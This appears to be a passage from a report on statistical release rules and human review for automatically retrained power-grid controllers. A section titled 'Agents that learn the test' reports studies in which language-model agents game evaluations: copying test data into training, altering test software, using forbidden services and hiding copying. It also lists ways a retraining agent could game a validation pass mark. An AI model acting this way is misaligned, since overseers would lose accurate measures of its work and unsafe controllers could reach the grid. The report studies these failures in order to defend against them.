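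On a test grid with 30 buses (the points where lines, generators and customers connect), a controller trained without a language model violated 7.41% of the limits. Adding the language model reduced this to 4.26%, and adding the expert reduced it to 2.53%. On a grid with 118 buses, the three figures were 9.61%, 9.33% and 8.29%. These differences are small compared with the variation between tests. The results come from one random seed and ten simulated days. Running the grid cost more with expert correction than with the language model alone, by about 10% on the smaller grid and 25% on the larger one.

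In all three studies, people wrote the language model's instructions, decided when it should intervene and supplied the simulator. The results are encouraging for software that selects and corrects training examples. But the researchers trained and tested their controllers in simulation, so a suggestion that exploited an incorrect line limit in the simulator would have looked like an improvement. None of the researchers tested whether a language model could detect that the simulator no longer matched a real grid. AutoRL's agents did repair a faulty grading program, but it was one for mathematics answers.

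### Several operators at once

Estmark's simulator also has to represent the neighbouring grids. The easiest way is to replay their recorded behaviour, but this becomes unreliable when the neighbours' software changes too.

Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, simulated a grid as a game. Some companies generate power and others buy it for consumers. Each chooses how much to produce or use, and all of them lose if supply and demand do not match. In each round one company, picked at random, may change its choice. It chooses action a with probability

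exp(T·u(a)) / Σ exp(T·u(b)),

where u(a) is the company's payoff from a, the sum covers every action b on its menu, and T determines how strongly it favours the best one. Companies without AI could consider only actions close to their current one, while companies with AI could consider every action.

Tapia and colleagues ran 50 simulations of 1,000 rounds for each level of AI use. With few AI users, total welfare rose and generally stayed high. With more AI users, it rose faster, but a growing number of simulations then fell into a much worse state that was hard to leave.

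The wider menu caused the collapse, because the formula gives even bad actions some chance of being chosen. If each bad action were a thousandth as likely as the best one, a company with 5 bad actions on its menu would choose one of them about 0.5% of the time, but a company with 500 would do so about 33% of the time. A wide menu also allows much bigger mistakes, which the other companies could not always make up for. When the AI users also had to stay close to their current action, the collapse did not occur, although welfare settled below the level of the best simulations. Giving AI users faster decisions, more reliable communications or a stronger preference for the best action did not cause a similar decline.

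RAND's summary for general readers adds that operators without AI struggled to understand the AI users' moves, but the model does not represent such confusion. It only gives those operators fewer options. The model also contains no reinforcement-learning controllers or line failures, and the researchers could not fully reproduce the earlier model they adapted. Their results are a good reason to test how controllers interact, but they do not show how likely problems are on a real grid.

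A simpler case shows why testing one controller alone can miss the problem. Suppose a line between Estmark and its neighbour has 100 megawatts of spare capacity. Estmark's candidate relieves congestion by moving 60 megawatts onto this line, and the neighbour's candidate does the same. Each company tests its candidate against the other's past behaviour, finds that the line would still have 40 megawatts to spare, and releases the candidate. On the first busy evening both controllers act, and the line is 20 megawatts over its limit.

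An operator with 40 controllers of its own could test them together in one simulator. To do the same, Estmark would need its neighbour's controller or a reliable description of how it responds, and an updated version of either after every change. Estmark can't replace that information with more computing.

### What a program can check

A program can check a choice if there is something independent to compare it with. It can compare the simulator's solar capacity with the connection register, and the training data with a protected copy. It can count the emergencies in the data and stop if one has disappeared since last week. It can also retrain without a suspicious month and measure how much the controller's actions change, and test every candidate controller over the same range of simulator parameters. With these checks, a retraining agent could safely propose many changes to the data and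 the mix of practice scenarios, and the grid experiments suggest that some of its proposals would be useful.

These checks depend on the accuracy of the records they use. If the connection register lists a solar farm a month late, the simulator can match the register perfectly during that month and still be wrong about the grid.

Some knowledge about a plant never appears in its measurements. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Stage Active Distribution Network Voltage Control via LLM-RL Collaboration*, give examples from local power networks. Written rules limit how often a transformer may adjust its voltage in a day. Staff have to switch some equipment by hand, so it is available only at certain hours. When something breaks or needs maintenance, operators may give instructions in ordinary language. Yang and colleagues use a language model partly because it can read such material, which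 is an advantage over an optimiser. An agent that read the maintenance log could learn that a week of strange readings came from a sensor replacement, not an emergency.

But the agent can read only what somebody has written down. An experienced engineer may know that two lines share the same towers and could fall together, even though they never have. She may also know that a line sags more than its records suggest on hot, still days, or that the neighbouring control room reacts differently at weekends. This knowledge determines which emergencies the controller should practise and how wide the simulator's ranges should be, so people who know the plant should make those choices. They should revisit them when new equipment arrives or a neighbouring control room changes its methods. Neither happens most weeks, so this need not delay routine retraining.

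## Do validation thresholds still protect after many updates?

Even with good training data and an accurate simulator, Estmark has to judge each candidate on a limited number of tests. A threshold that works well for one candidate may protect much less when a new candidate arrives every week, so it helps to work out first what a single round of testing can show.

### What one round of testing can show

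Suppose that a scenario is one day of operation, and that a candidate fails if an overload disconnects a line. If the candidate fails on a share p of all days, its chance of getting through n independent test days without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. After a clean run, Estmark can reject, with 95% confidence, every value of p that would have made such a run less than 5% likely. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

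p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

If a candidate had no failures on Estmark's 400 hidden test days, that would therefore show only that its failure rate is probably below 0.75%, or nearly three days a year. To show that the rate is probably below 1 in 10,000, the candidate would need about 30,000 test days without a failure. If it failed once, it would need about 47,000 days in total.

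Thirty thousand days is 82 years, so Estmark would have to simulate nearly all of them. It could make 75 variations of each of its 400 test days by changing the outages or the cloud cover. But a candidate that copes with a calm Tuesday in May will probably cope with most variations of that Tuesday, so the variations provide much less evidence than separate days would. A standard correction divides the number of scenarios by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variations per day and ρ measures how closely their results agree, from 0 for no relation to 1 for identical results. If ρ is 0.5, the 30,000 scenarios are equivalent to about 790 independent ones, which supports a failure rate of 1 in 260. Counting each five-minute step as a separate test would be an even worse mistake, because a line that is overloaded at 14:00 is likely to be overloaded at 14:05.

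The scenarios also have to resemble the conditions the controller will meet. If a dangerous kind of storm occurs on one day in 730, there is a 58% chance that 400 randomly chosen days will include no such storm. Estmark can add storms on purpose, but it then has to weight them by how often they occur, and that frequency is not well known for rare storms. Adding scenarios also can't correct an error in the simulator, such as an outdated figure for solar capacity.

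### Requiring evidence of an improvement

A low failure rate doesn't show that a candidate is better than the controller it would replace. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) presents a release rule that tests for improvement ("policy" in the title means a controller). The rule uses logs from the current controller, so nobody has to put the candidate into service or simulate it first.

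The method starts with the return Rᵢ for each logged episode i, such as a day. The return is the total reward, with later rewards discounted, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. It then multiplies each return by a weight:

wᵢ = product over all steps t of [P_new(aₜ | sₜ) / P_old(aₜ | sₜ)].

Here P_old is the probability that the current controller takes the recorded action aₜ in state sₜ, and P_new is the same probability for the candidate. Days on which the candidate would have been likelier to act as the current controller did count for more. The average of Xᵢ = wᵢRᵢ then estimates the return the candidate would have earned. In one version of the rule, the candidate goes into service only if

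X̄ − t·s/√n ≥ ρ₋,

where X̄ is the average over n days, s is the standard deviation, and t is about 1.65 for 95% confidence with plenty of data. The operator chooses the required return ρ₋, and the current controller's return is the natural choice. If the candidate misses it, the current controller stays.

Because of the weights, this can require a great deal of data. Suppose Estmark's current controller makes 29 decisions a day, choosing between two actions with equal probability, and the candidate chooses them with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The weights then have a variance of 1.04²⁹ − 1, or about 2.1. If all returns are close to 1, Estmark needs about 21,000 days of logs, or 58 years, to bring the standard error down to 0.01, even though the two controllers behave much alike. If the current controller always takes the same action in the same state, the method tends to underestimate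 any candidate that would act differently. This is safe, but it usually means the candidate never enters service.

The formula above also assumes that the average follows a bell curve. Thomas and colleagues offer a more cautious bound without that assumption. In their trials with up to 2,000 samples, it never made an error, although it was set to allow errors 5% of the time. This caution also requires more data. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) compares this kind of rule with an alternative, but used settings for the rule that gave only 10% confidence, or none at all, probably because higher confidence would have let very few new controllers through.

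Adding a model of the plant can reduce the amount of data needed. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) tests a method of this kind on a standard benchmark in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill. The method accepted better controllers than weighting alone, mainly because weighting could not approve a controller that differed much from the old one. However, most of the candidates were good, so any rule that approved more of them would have looked better.

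Estmark has a simulator, so it can avoid the weights altogether by running both controllers on the same test days. Let d̄ be the candidate's average daily saving and s the standard deviation of the savings. The rule is then to release the candidate only if

d̄ − 1.65s/√n > 0.

If s is €8,000 and the candidate saves an average of €1,000 a day over 400 test days, the left side is €340 and the candidate passes. If its true average saving is €200 a day, Estmark would need about 4,400 test days to give it a 50% chance of passing. Weekly retraining usually produces small improvements, so a strict test would reject most of them. Estmark would then be tempted to accept any candidate that is not much worse than the current controller, which is a much riskier rule to apply repeatedly.

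Thomas and colleagues also assume that the plant stays the same, and they warn that their guarantees are only approximate if it doesn't. More data can't remove this difficulty. Estmark retrains because its grid changes, so the guarantee is weakest when retraining is most useful.

### Fifty-two tests a year

Suppose a test wrongly passes 5% of unacceptable candidates. That may be tolerable once. If the pipeline produces an unacceptable candidate every week and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes within a year is

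1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93%.

This example is deliberately pessimistic, because a sensible pipeline won't produce 52 bad candidates in a row. If 1 candidate in 10 is unacceptable, the chance of a bad release in a year falls to about 23%. But an operator with 40 such controllers would run 2,080 tests a year and could expect about ten bad releases.

Thomas and colleagues also considered repeated updates. Their ICML 2015 paper incorrectly put the chance of at least one bad approval over k rounds at no more than 2δ, where δ is the error rate of a single test. Thomas (2017) corrected the bound to kδ, up to a maximum of 1, in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*. With 52 rounds at 5%, kδ is 2.6, so the maximum of 1 applies and the bound guarantees nothing.

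Estmark could keep the risk for the whole year at 5% by setting each test's error rate at 0.05/52, or about 0.1%. The factor of 1.65 in the release rule would rise to about 3.1, and Estmark would need roughly three and a half times as many test days to detect the same saving. Each further year would require a stricter test.

These sums treat every bad approval as a separate event, but a bad controller can become the standard for judging the next one.

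### How small losses add up

Drug researchers noticed this problem, which they call bio-creep, in trials that test whether a new drug is "not much worse" than an existing one. If each new drug only has to come close to the last one approved, a series of successful trials can end with a drug that is much worse than the first. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies the same kind of gradual deterioration in software that updates automatically.

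Their rule for an acceptable update uses several measures of performance, m₁ to m_K, where higher is better, and a margin εₖ for each. A new version g is an acceptable replacement for version f if

mₖ(g) ≥ mₖ(f) − εₖ for every measure k,

and g is strictly better than f on at least one measure. The example in the study is software that diagnoses a disease. Its two measures are sensitivity, the share of sick patients it detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. The margin on both is 5 percentage points.

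This rule allows a steady decline. Suppose version A scores 80% on both sensitivity and specificity. Version B loses half the margin on sensitivity and gains a quarter of it on specificity, so it scores 77.5% and 81.25%. Version C then loses half the margin on specificity and gains a quarter of it on sensitivity, so it scores 78.75% on both. B is acceptable compared with A, and C is acceptable compared with B, but C is worse than A on both measures. After ten updates in this pattern, both scores would be 73.75%, even though every update met the rule.

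Feng and colleagues compared six approval policies, which here are rules for accepting updates:

- Fixed keeps the first version and approves nothing else.
- Blind approves everything.
- Reset tests each candidate against the latest approved version, with a 5% error rate.
- Baseline tests each candidate against the first version, also with a 5% error rate.
- BAC, which stands for bad approval count, requires a candidate to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far. It also limits the total risk of error across many tests.
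- BABR, for bad approval and benchmark ratios, makes the same comparisons but allows more risk after proven improvements.

BAC assigns each candidate's test a permitted chance of error, and these may total no more than 0.2 within any window of 15 time steps. When a test drops out of the window, its share becomes available again. BAC compares the candidate with approved versions, starting with the oldest, and stops at the first failure, so extra comparisons don't require a stricter error rate. The tests use only data that arrived after the developer proposed the candidate, so the developer can't have trained the candidate on them.

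Under BABR, an approved version that is clearly better than the previous benchmark becomes the new benchmark. The budget is then 0.2 × (1 + b), where b is the number of new benchmarks in the window. Developers can therefore get updates approved faster by producing real improvements, but not by swapping between equally good versions.

In the first simulation, the developer kept proposing versions like B and C for 200 time steps. In the second, the candidates improved for 15 steps, then switched between getting worse and getting better every ten steps. In the third, which most resembles ordinary weekly retraining, the developer retrained the same simple model on a growing set of data. The table gives sensitivity from each simulation, averaged over 50 runs.

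| Policy | Steady decline: final sensitivity | Rise and fall: final sensitivity | Growing data: average sensitivity over the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Blind | not reported | 71.1% | 92.2% |
| Reset | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| Baseline | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
| BAC | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |
| BABR | 77.7% | 79.9% | 82.5% |

Under steady decline, Reset replaced the software about nine times and lost around 7 points on both measures. BAC and BABR each approved about one update and then stopped, because the next version would have been worse than the original on both measures. Baseline stopped at about the same point.

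Baseline did badly when quality rose and fell. Once the software had become much better than the first version, it could lose most of that improvement and still pass. BAC and BABR prevented this because they also compared candidates with the best earlier versions. Reset did slightly better than both in that simulation, so comparing only with the latest version isn't always harmful. But Estmark can't tell beforehand whether its candidates will resemble those in the first simulation or the second.

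Estmark's own specification has this kind of gap. Like the FDA's plans, it compares each candidate with the first approved controller and the current one. Suppose updates in spring bring costs down to 8% below the first controller's. Over the next ten weeks, ten candidates each cost 0.9% more than the one before and have slightly less overload. All ten pass, because none costs over 1% more than the current controller, and the last costs only 0.6% more than the first approved controller. By then, the entire saving from spring is gone. If Estmark compared each candidate with every approved version, the second of the ten would fail, because it would cost 1.8% more than the controller from the end of spring.

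### What the comparisons cost

The extra computing is modest. If one controller takes about 20 minutes to run through the 400 test days, testing a year's worth of earlier versions would take about 17 hours on one processor, or under an hour on 20.

The larger drawback of BAC and BABR is that they delay good updates. When the developer retrained on a growing dataset, all the policies except Fixed ended with nearly the same accuracy, but BAC and BABR took longer to reach it. Their average sensitivity over the run was about 10 points below Blind's. Blind did well because nearly all the candidates in that simulation were improvements. The other policies caught up once a candidate's improvement was large enough to detect with a small test. In a further simulation, where every candidate was 4 points better than the current version on both measures, average sensitivity was 75.3% under BAC, 77.1%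 under Reset and 79.0% under Blind.

Bad approvals can also accumulate over many updates. BAC limits the expected number to 0.2 in any 15 steps, so Estmark could still expect up to about 0.7 a year with weekly updates. A longer window would give stronger protection but leave less of the error budget for each test. Feng and colleagues conclude that no automatic rule they studied can control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. They suggest that experts could do a full analysis every couple of years and let software approve updates in between. Two years is probably too long for a grid that gains new equipment every few months.

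The study covers software that informs a doctor but excludes software that prescribes treatment. A diagnosis is right or wrong whether or not anyone acts on it, so researchers can compare two versions' diagnoses of the same patient. A grid controller, however, changes the outcome, so Estmark can see what the other controller would have done on the same evening only in a simulator. The study still gives strong reasons to expect gradual deterioration under a careless rule, but its error guarantees would hold at Estmark only as far as the simulator is accurate.

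### When conditions change

In most of the simulations, the patient population stayed the same over time, but Feng and colleagues also tried conditions that rose and fell in cycles. BAC still controlled errors well as long as the candidates stayed in the same order from best to worst. It failed when the order changed. Every candidate in that test was worse on average than the current version, but BAC approved some that looked better at certain times. Final sensitivity was 63.3%, compared with 77.3% when the original version was kept.

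A power grid could easily behave like this. A candidate might beat the current controller in June, when solar output causes most of the congestion, and do worse in December, when heating does. Including test days from every season would help with this, but not with a change still under way, such as the growth of solar power, because the archive contains only past days.

*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) describes a method that handles changing conditions by running many approval rules side by side, instead of fixing one in advance. Some rules are optimistic and approve updates quickly, while others are cautious. As results come in, the method gives more weight to the rules that have worked well.

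The method can also abstain, leaving a person to manage without the software's answer. Each abstention counts as a fixed loss δ. If conditions change only gradually, the average loss stays below δ + ε, where ε is a small margin that the user chooses. In tests, the method abstained more when performance often dropped and approved updates quickly when conditions were stable.

For Estmark, abstaining would mean switching the controller off and paying generators, so this gives the fallback a formal role in the approval rule. But the guarantee covers only an average. Suppose losses run from 0 to 1, δ is 0.05 and ε is 0.01. If the loss is 0.02 in 95 of 100 weeks and 0.82 in the other five, the average is exactly 0.06, or δ + ε. That might be acceptable for money, but five very bad weeks on a power grid could include a blackout. Losing a major line is also not a gradual change. The method sometimes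 averages the outputs of several versions, which works for the probability of a disease but not for a switch that must be open or closed.

### Using the same test days again

BAC tests each candidate on data that arrived after the developer proposed it. Estmark reuses the same 400 hidden days every week, and hiding them is not enough to keep the test reliable.

With a standard deviation of €8,000 and 400 test days, the average saving has a standard error of €400 a day. Suppose a retraining agent produces 100 candidates that are all exactly as good as the current controller, and their errors on the test days are independent. The best of them will typically appear to save about €1,000 a day. The release rule requires only €660, so this candidate would usually pass despite having no advantage. This could happen without the agent cheating or seeing any of the test days, because it tries many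 candidates and keeps the one with the best score.

Software can learn even more about a test by combining scores. Suppose somebody tosses 400 coins, hides the results, and tells a player how many coins each set of guesses gets right. The player submits about 100 sets of random guesses, reverses every set that got fewer than half right, and then takes a majority vote for each coin. The final set will be right for about 65% of those 400 coins but only about half of any new tosses, because the player has learned only about the test.

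Thomas and colleagues avoid this by using their test data for a single decision. Estmark could do the same by dividing its 400 days into ten batches of 40 and using each batch once. But 40 days without a failure would let Estmark claim only that the failure rate is below about 7%, and the batches would run out after ten weeks. Collecting 400 new days of data would take more than a year.

A workable compromise is to restrict what each test reveals. Estmark could limit the agent to one formal test a week and report only a pass or a fail, while allowing it unlimited use of a separate set of practice days. Estmark should count every attempt, including failures, because a pass on the twentieth attempt is much weaker evidence than a pass on the first. Feng and colleagues also mention methods from differential privacy, which limits how much a published result reveals about the data behind it. They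 note that these methods can't evaluate an update that uses a new kind of measurement, which would be a problem when a battery arrives.

Estmark's choice of which days to hide also matters. If Wednesday is a test day while Tuesday and Thursday are in the training data, a candidate may do well on Wednesday by repeating what worked on the neighbouring days. Hiding whole weeks would make this harder.

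### Agents that learn the test

A retraining agent may find shortcuts of this kind by itself. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language-model agents on three data-analysis tasks, each with a shortcut that raised the score on a visible test but failed on a hidden one. In one task, the visible test contained near-copies of the training examples, so an agent could look up an answer instead of learning to predict it. In another, several examples came from the same source, which allowed a similar lookup. The third task was pure noise, much like the coins.

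Across all runs, 57.1% of judgements found that the final result depended on a shortcut. The rate ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. It was over 70% on the two lookup tasks and 16.3% on the noise task. In most of the runs judged to depend on a shortcut, the agents had named the shortcut or questioned the method but went ahead.

A written warning against such shortcuts reduced the rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%. Asking the agents to assess the validity of each experiment as they recorded it made no difference. Prasad and colleagues planted the shortcuts and told the agents to raise the visible score, so the rates are weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary work. The small effect of the warning is more useful, and it supports Estmark's rule denying the pipeline access to the test days.

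*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied agents on a job closer to retraining. Each agent had ten hours and one powerful processor to improve a small language model's performance on a particular test, in a subject such as mathematics, programming or health advice. The agents chose their own data and methods, but were not allowed to train on the test questions, alter the test software or submit a different model.

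The agents broke all of these rules at some point. One put the test questions in its training data, repeated ten times. In early trials, another altered the test software to raise its score, and the researchers then changed the instructions and added an automatic check for cheating. In a later run, an agent acknowledged that it was not allowed to use a particular service to generate training data, struggled for several hours, and then used it anyway. The researchers think the instruction was probably no longer in the text the model was working from.

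Claude Opus 4.6 had the best overall score, and the check also flagged it most often, 12 times in 84 runs. In one case, it copied test problems into its training data and renamed the functions, which made the copying harder to detect. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-best score and no flags, so good performance doesn't require cheating.

Some of the flagged behaviour is harder to classify. Opus 4.6 looked at which test questions its model had failed and wrote new training examples for those weaknesses. A good engineer at Estmark might do much the same after seeing a candidate fail on cold evenings. This is a sensible way to improve a controller, but Estmark can't then use the same evenings to test whether it handles cold evenings in general, so detailed failure reports should come only from the practice days.

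Agents have become better at this work since the first results. Rank and colleagues reported a best average of 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the developers' official models, and the later conference version of *PostTrainBench* gives 27.9%. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports 36.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the small models, where the official version scored 44.8%. On one skill, calling other software correctly, the agent's model scored 93.5%, compared with 84.0% for the official one. The strongest results are on narrow tasks with a clear score. Estmark's validation test is also such a task, so an agent may become very good at passing it before it becomes good at running a grid.

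A June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how cheating can distort a measurement. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, tried to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. In some tasks, the model revealed hidden tests or extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested in the same way.

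The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted the cheating attempts as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a 95% range from 13 to 11,400 hours. The range was so wide because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data. METR doesn't regard any of these figures as reliable. It could choose how to score the attempts only because it had noticed the cheating. An operator that missed it would have recorded the highest figure.

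None of these experiments involved a plant controller. The danger comes from the agent that prepares the candidate controller, because the candidate can switch power lines but can't rewrite its own test. At Estmark, such an agent might copy test days into the training data, remove difficult outages from the simulator, or submit candidates until one passed by chance. It might also edit the pass mark if it had permission. Any of these actions would improve the recorded result without making the grid safer.

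### Who should set, see and change thresholds

People should set the thresholds, because test results can't determine how many minutes of overload are worth a given saving. The engineers who set them should not be the ones who need the next candidate to pass. They should also record the failure rate that the tests can support. If 400 clean days support only 0.75%, engineers who claim 1 in 10,000 have to explain what other evidence supports that figure.

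The agent can know the objectives, the measures and even the pass marks. Estmark's specification already hides the test days from it, and should also hide detailed scores from those days. The same restrictions should apply to the engineers who tune the pipeline, since people can overfit to a test too. The separate program that controls releases should compare each candidate with every approved version and count the attempts.

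An agent could usefully suggest new test scenarios, but a person should decide whether to add them, because easy tests can lower the average failure rate even if the controller hasn't improved. If a candidate fails on 4 of 400 days, its failure rate is 1%, and adding 400 easy days that it passes halves that rate. Removing a day because its data looks faulty can also lower the rate, so a person should decide that too.

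Any change to the test should wait until the current candidate has passed or failed the old one. Estmark should then rerun the earlier approved versions under the new test, so that nobody mistakes a score change caused by the test for a change in the controllers. The specification's 26-week expiry is a good time to change the test. Engineers could replace the hidden days that the pipeline has used most, compare the current controller with the best earlier ones on fresh data, and decide whether to allow a new error budget for the next 26 weeks.

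## Can people recognise a bad retraining decision, before or after release?

Estmark's tests will sometimes pass a bad candidate, so it matters whether a person would notice what the tests missed. An engineer might notice before release, when she has hours or days to study the candidate and can still reject it. An auditor might notice weeks later, when reviewing past choices with the operating records. Control-room staff might notice in real time and reverse a switching action within minutes.

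Most experiments on human oversight resemble the real-time case, in which a person sees an AI's advice and soon accepts or rejects it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that the controlled studies mostly use artificial checking tasks, and that much of the other literature is conceptual. An engineer with an afternoon and a simulator has time to run tests before deciding, so the results need some adjustment before they apply to her.

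### When people and AI decide together

The broadest evidence comes from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, measured differences with Hedges' g, which is roughly

g = (average score of one group − average score of the other) / standard deviation.

Across 106 experiments, people with AI beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports a gain of 0.46 where the person was better and a loss of 0.54 where the AI was. The losses came in decision tasks, while tasks such as writing showed gains. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect either way.

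A newer analysis covers only generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers and found much the same pattern. People working with AI scored 0.53 higher than people alone, but 0.35 lower than the better of people alone and AI alone. Only 171 of the results support the second figure, because few experiments also tested the AI by itself. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Results varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor prediction for any one workplace.

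Deciding whether to release a candidate is a decision task, and on a routine candidate the automated tests may well be better at it than a person. But Estmark's reviewer can do less harm than the people in most of these experiments, because she can refuse a candidate that passed the tests but can't release one that failed. If she wrongly refused one good candidate in ten, the grid would run on an older controller for about five weeks a year. The more serious danger is that she approves everything, in which case the review takes 16 hours a week and catches no bad candidates.

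The 2026 analysis also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, but dividing the work suits Estmark, where software can run 400 test days and the engineer can ask whether two lines share the same towers.

### Experiments in control rooms

In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) had 47 participants run a simulated formaldehyde plant through three emergencies of 15 to 18 minutes each. One group had written procedures on screen. The other also had AI suggestions, which gave the likely cause of a fault and, with the help of reinforcement learning, an exact value for the control setting.

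The group with suggestions reacted faster, followed the prescribed actions more accurately and reported a lower workload. But both groups recovered the plant about equally often, and the group without suggestions scored higher on overall performance. According to the abstract, the AI support increased situational awareness, meaning a person's grasp of what is happening in the plant. In the comparison between groups, however, the group with suggestions scored lower on it. Eye tracking showed that they looked at the suggestions more than at the procedures.

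Abbas and colleagues treated the AI's suggestions as optimal, so their experiment shows how people follow good advice under pressure, but not whether they would reject bad advice. The findings apply reasonably well to Estmark's control-room staff, who watch a controller that is usually right, but hardly at all to an engineer who reviews a candidate over two days.

There is less evidence from real grid control rooms. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, one of the first AI decision-support tools in a transmission operator's control room. The tool offers staff several plans for relieving congestion, and they decide which to use. The paper describes the use of such tools in control rooms as still at an early stage. The paper sets out a design and does not measure how often staff reject a bad plan.

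Day-ahead planning is closer to the pace of a candidate review. In *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control*, Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues (2023) had a learned controller plan switching actions for a simulated grid with 118 substations. They then kept the plan fixed and changed the wind output. In two cases they raised or lowered all of it by 10%, and in two more they raised it by 25% in one half of the grid and cut it by 25% in the other. Over 75% of the actions still reduced congestion compared with doing nothing, but a small share made overloads far worse.

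Nobody could have reliably identified the fragile actions from the original forecast alone, but a reviewer with an afternoon could run the four altered cases and find many of them. Extra time is therefore useful mainly for running more checks. Studying the controller's choices for longer would probably achieve little, since *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies for Power Grid Operations* (Marzari, Leofante and Marchesini) says that people can't readily understand such decisions and that explaining them is an open problem.

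### Checking finished work

Some experiments ask people to check work that an AI has already completed, which is much closer to approval before release. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks and a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a fault that made the automatic checks fail, and sometimes had a fault that the checks missed. Participants readily identified the faults that made the checks fail, but they often missed the others while feeling highly confident. Some made only general checks, some never produced the evidence that would have exposed the fault, and some saw the evidence and misread it.

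A silent fault in code is a good analogue for a candidate that passes Estmark's tests but performs badly on the grid. The experiment suggests that a pass can discourage people from giving such a candidate the closer look it needs. Better presentation may not solve this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of how people check the record of an agent's steps. Participants missed small but important errors. A new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate.

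Peer review at scientific journals is the best comparison for untimed expert review. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article about peer review, describes a trial in which researchers planted nine major errors in each of three papers and sent the papers to reviewers for the *British Medical Journal*. Between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each paper, and on average they found 2.6 to 3 of the nine errors. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites another trial, in which 203 reviewers examined a paper with ten major errors. On average they found about a third of the errors, and 68% of them missed that the paper's conclusions did not follow from its results.

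If Estmark's reviewer caught 30% of harmful candidates, q in the earlier cost calculation would be 0.3. With the same invented figures (1 harmful candidate in 100 and €10,000 per review), reviewing every candidate would be worthwhile if releasing a harmful one cost more than about €3.3 million. Review would therefore still be justified where a blackout is possible.

Her true figure could be higher. Reviewers in one trial at the same journal spent about two hours on a paper, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, whereas Estmark allows 16 hours and lets its engineers rerun the tests. She also needs to find only one serious fault to refuse a candidate. If a candidate had three unrelated faults and she had a 30% chance of finding each, she would find at least one 66% of the time. However, every paper in those trials contained major errors, while most of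 Estmark's candidates are sound.

The faults may also be harder to spot when an AI wrote the supporting report. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that training on human approval teaches a system to produce work that looks correct to people, and that its mistakes may not resemble the mistakes reviewers know from human work. It does not measure either effect. The argument applies more to what a retraining agent writes about a candidate than to the candidate itself, which learned from simulated power flows rather than from human approval.

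### How reliable software wears reviewers down

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking for independent evidence. It can make a reviewer overlook a problem that the software didn't flag, or follow a wrong recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, considers how this bias could affect nuclear safety reviews, which can take months.

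Much of the evidence he cites comes from medicine. In a randomised study across 13 US states, accurate AI advice raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points. When the biased advice came with explanations, accuracy was still 9.1 points below the starting level, which was not a statistically significant improvement over biased advice alone. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 analysis found that people gained more from AI that gave explanations. Both findings can be true, since explanations may help people use good advice without protecting them from bad advice.

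Slow review removes the time pressure, but Stein argues that it gradually makes reviewers careless. If an aid is right 95% of the time, its users learn that checking is usually wasted effort, and the worst failures come after they have learned it. At Estmark, where 1 candidate in 100 is harmful, someone reviewing one candidate a week would see a harmful one about every two years. If four engineers took turns, each would see one about every eight years, and few people could stay suspicious for that long. AI is still rare in nuclear review, so Stein is extrapolating from medicine, aviation and the military, and he says direct evidence is limited.

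*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a review from August 2026, gives the fullest argument that the work of overseeing agents itself makes oversight worse. An agent takes over the work, so the person who oversees it practises less and gradually loses the skill and the sense of what is normal. After repeated requests for approval, she stops reading them closely. If developers then treat her approvals as a sign of success, further training can teach the agent to produce whatever a tired reviewer accepts. Mitchell and colleagues trace the central idea to Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 called it an irony of automation that the more a system can do alone, the less prepared people are to take over when it fails.

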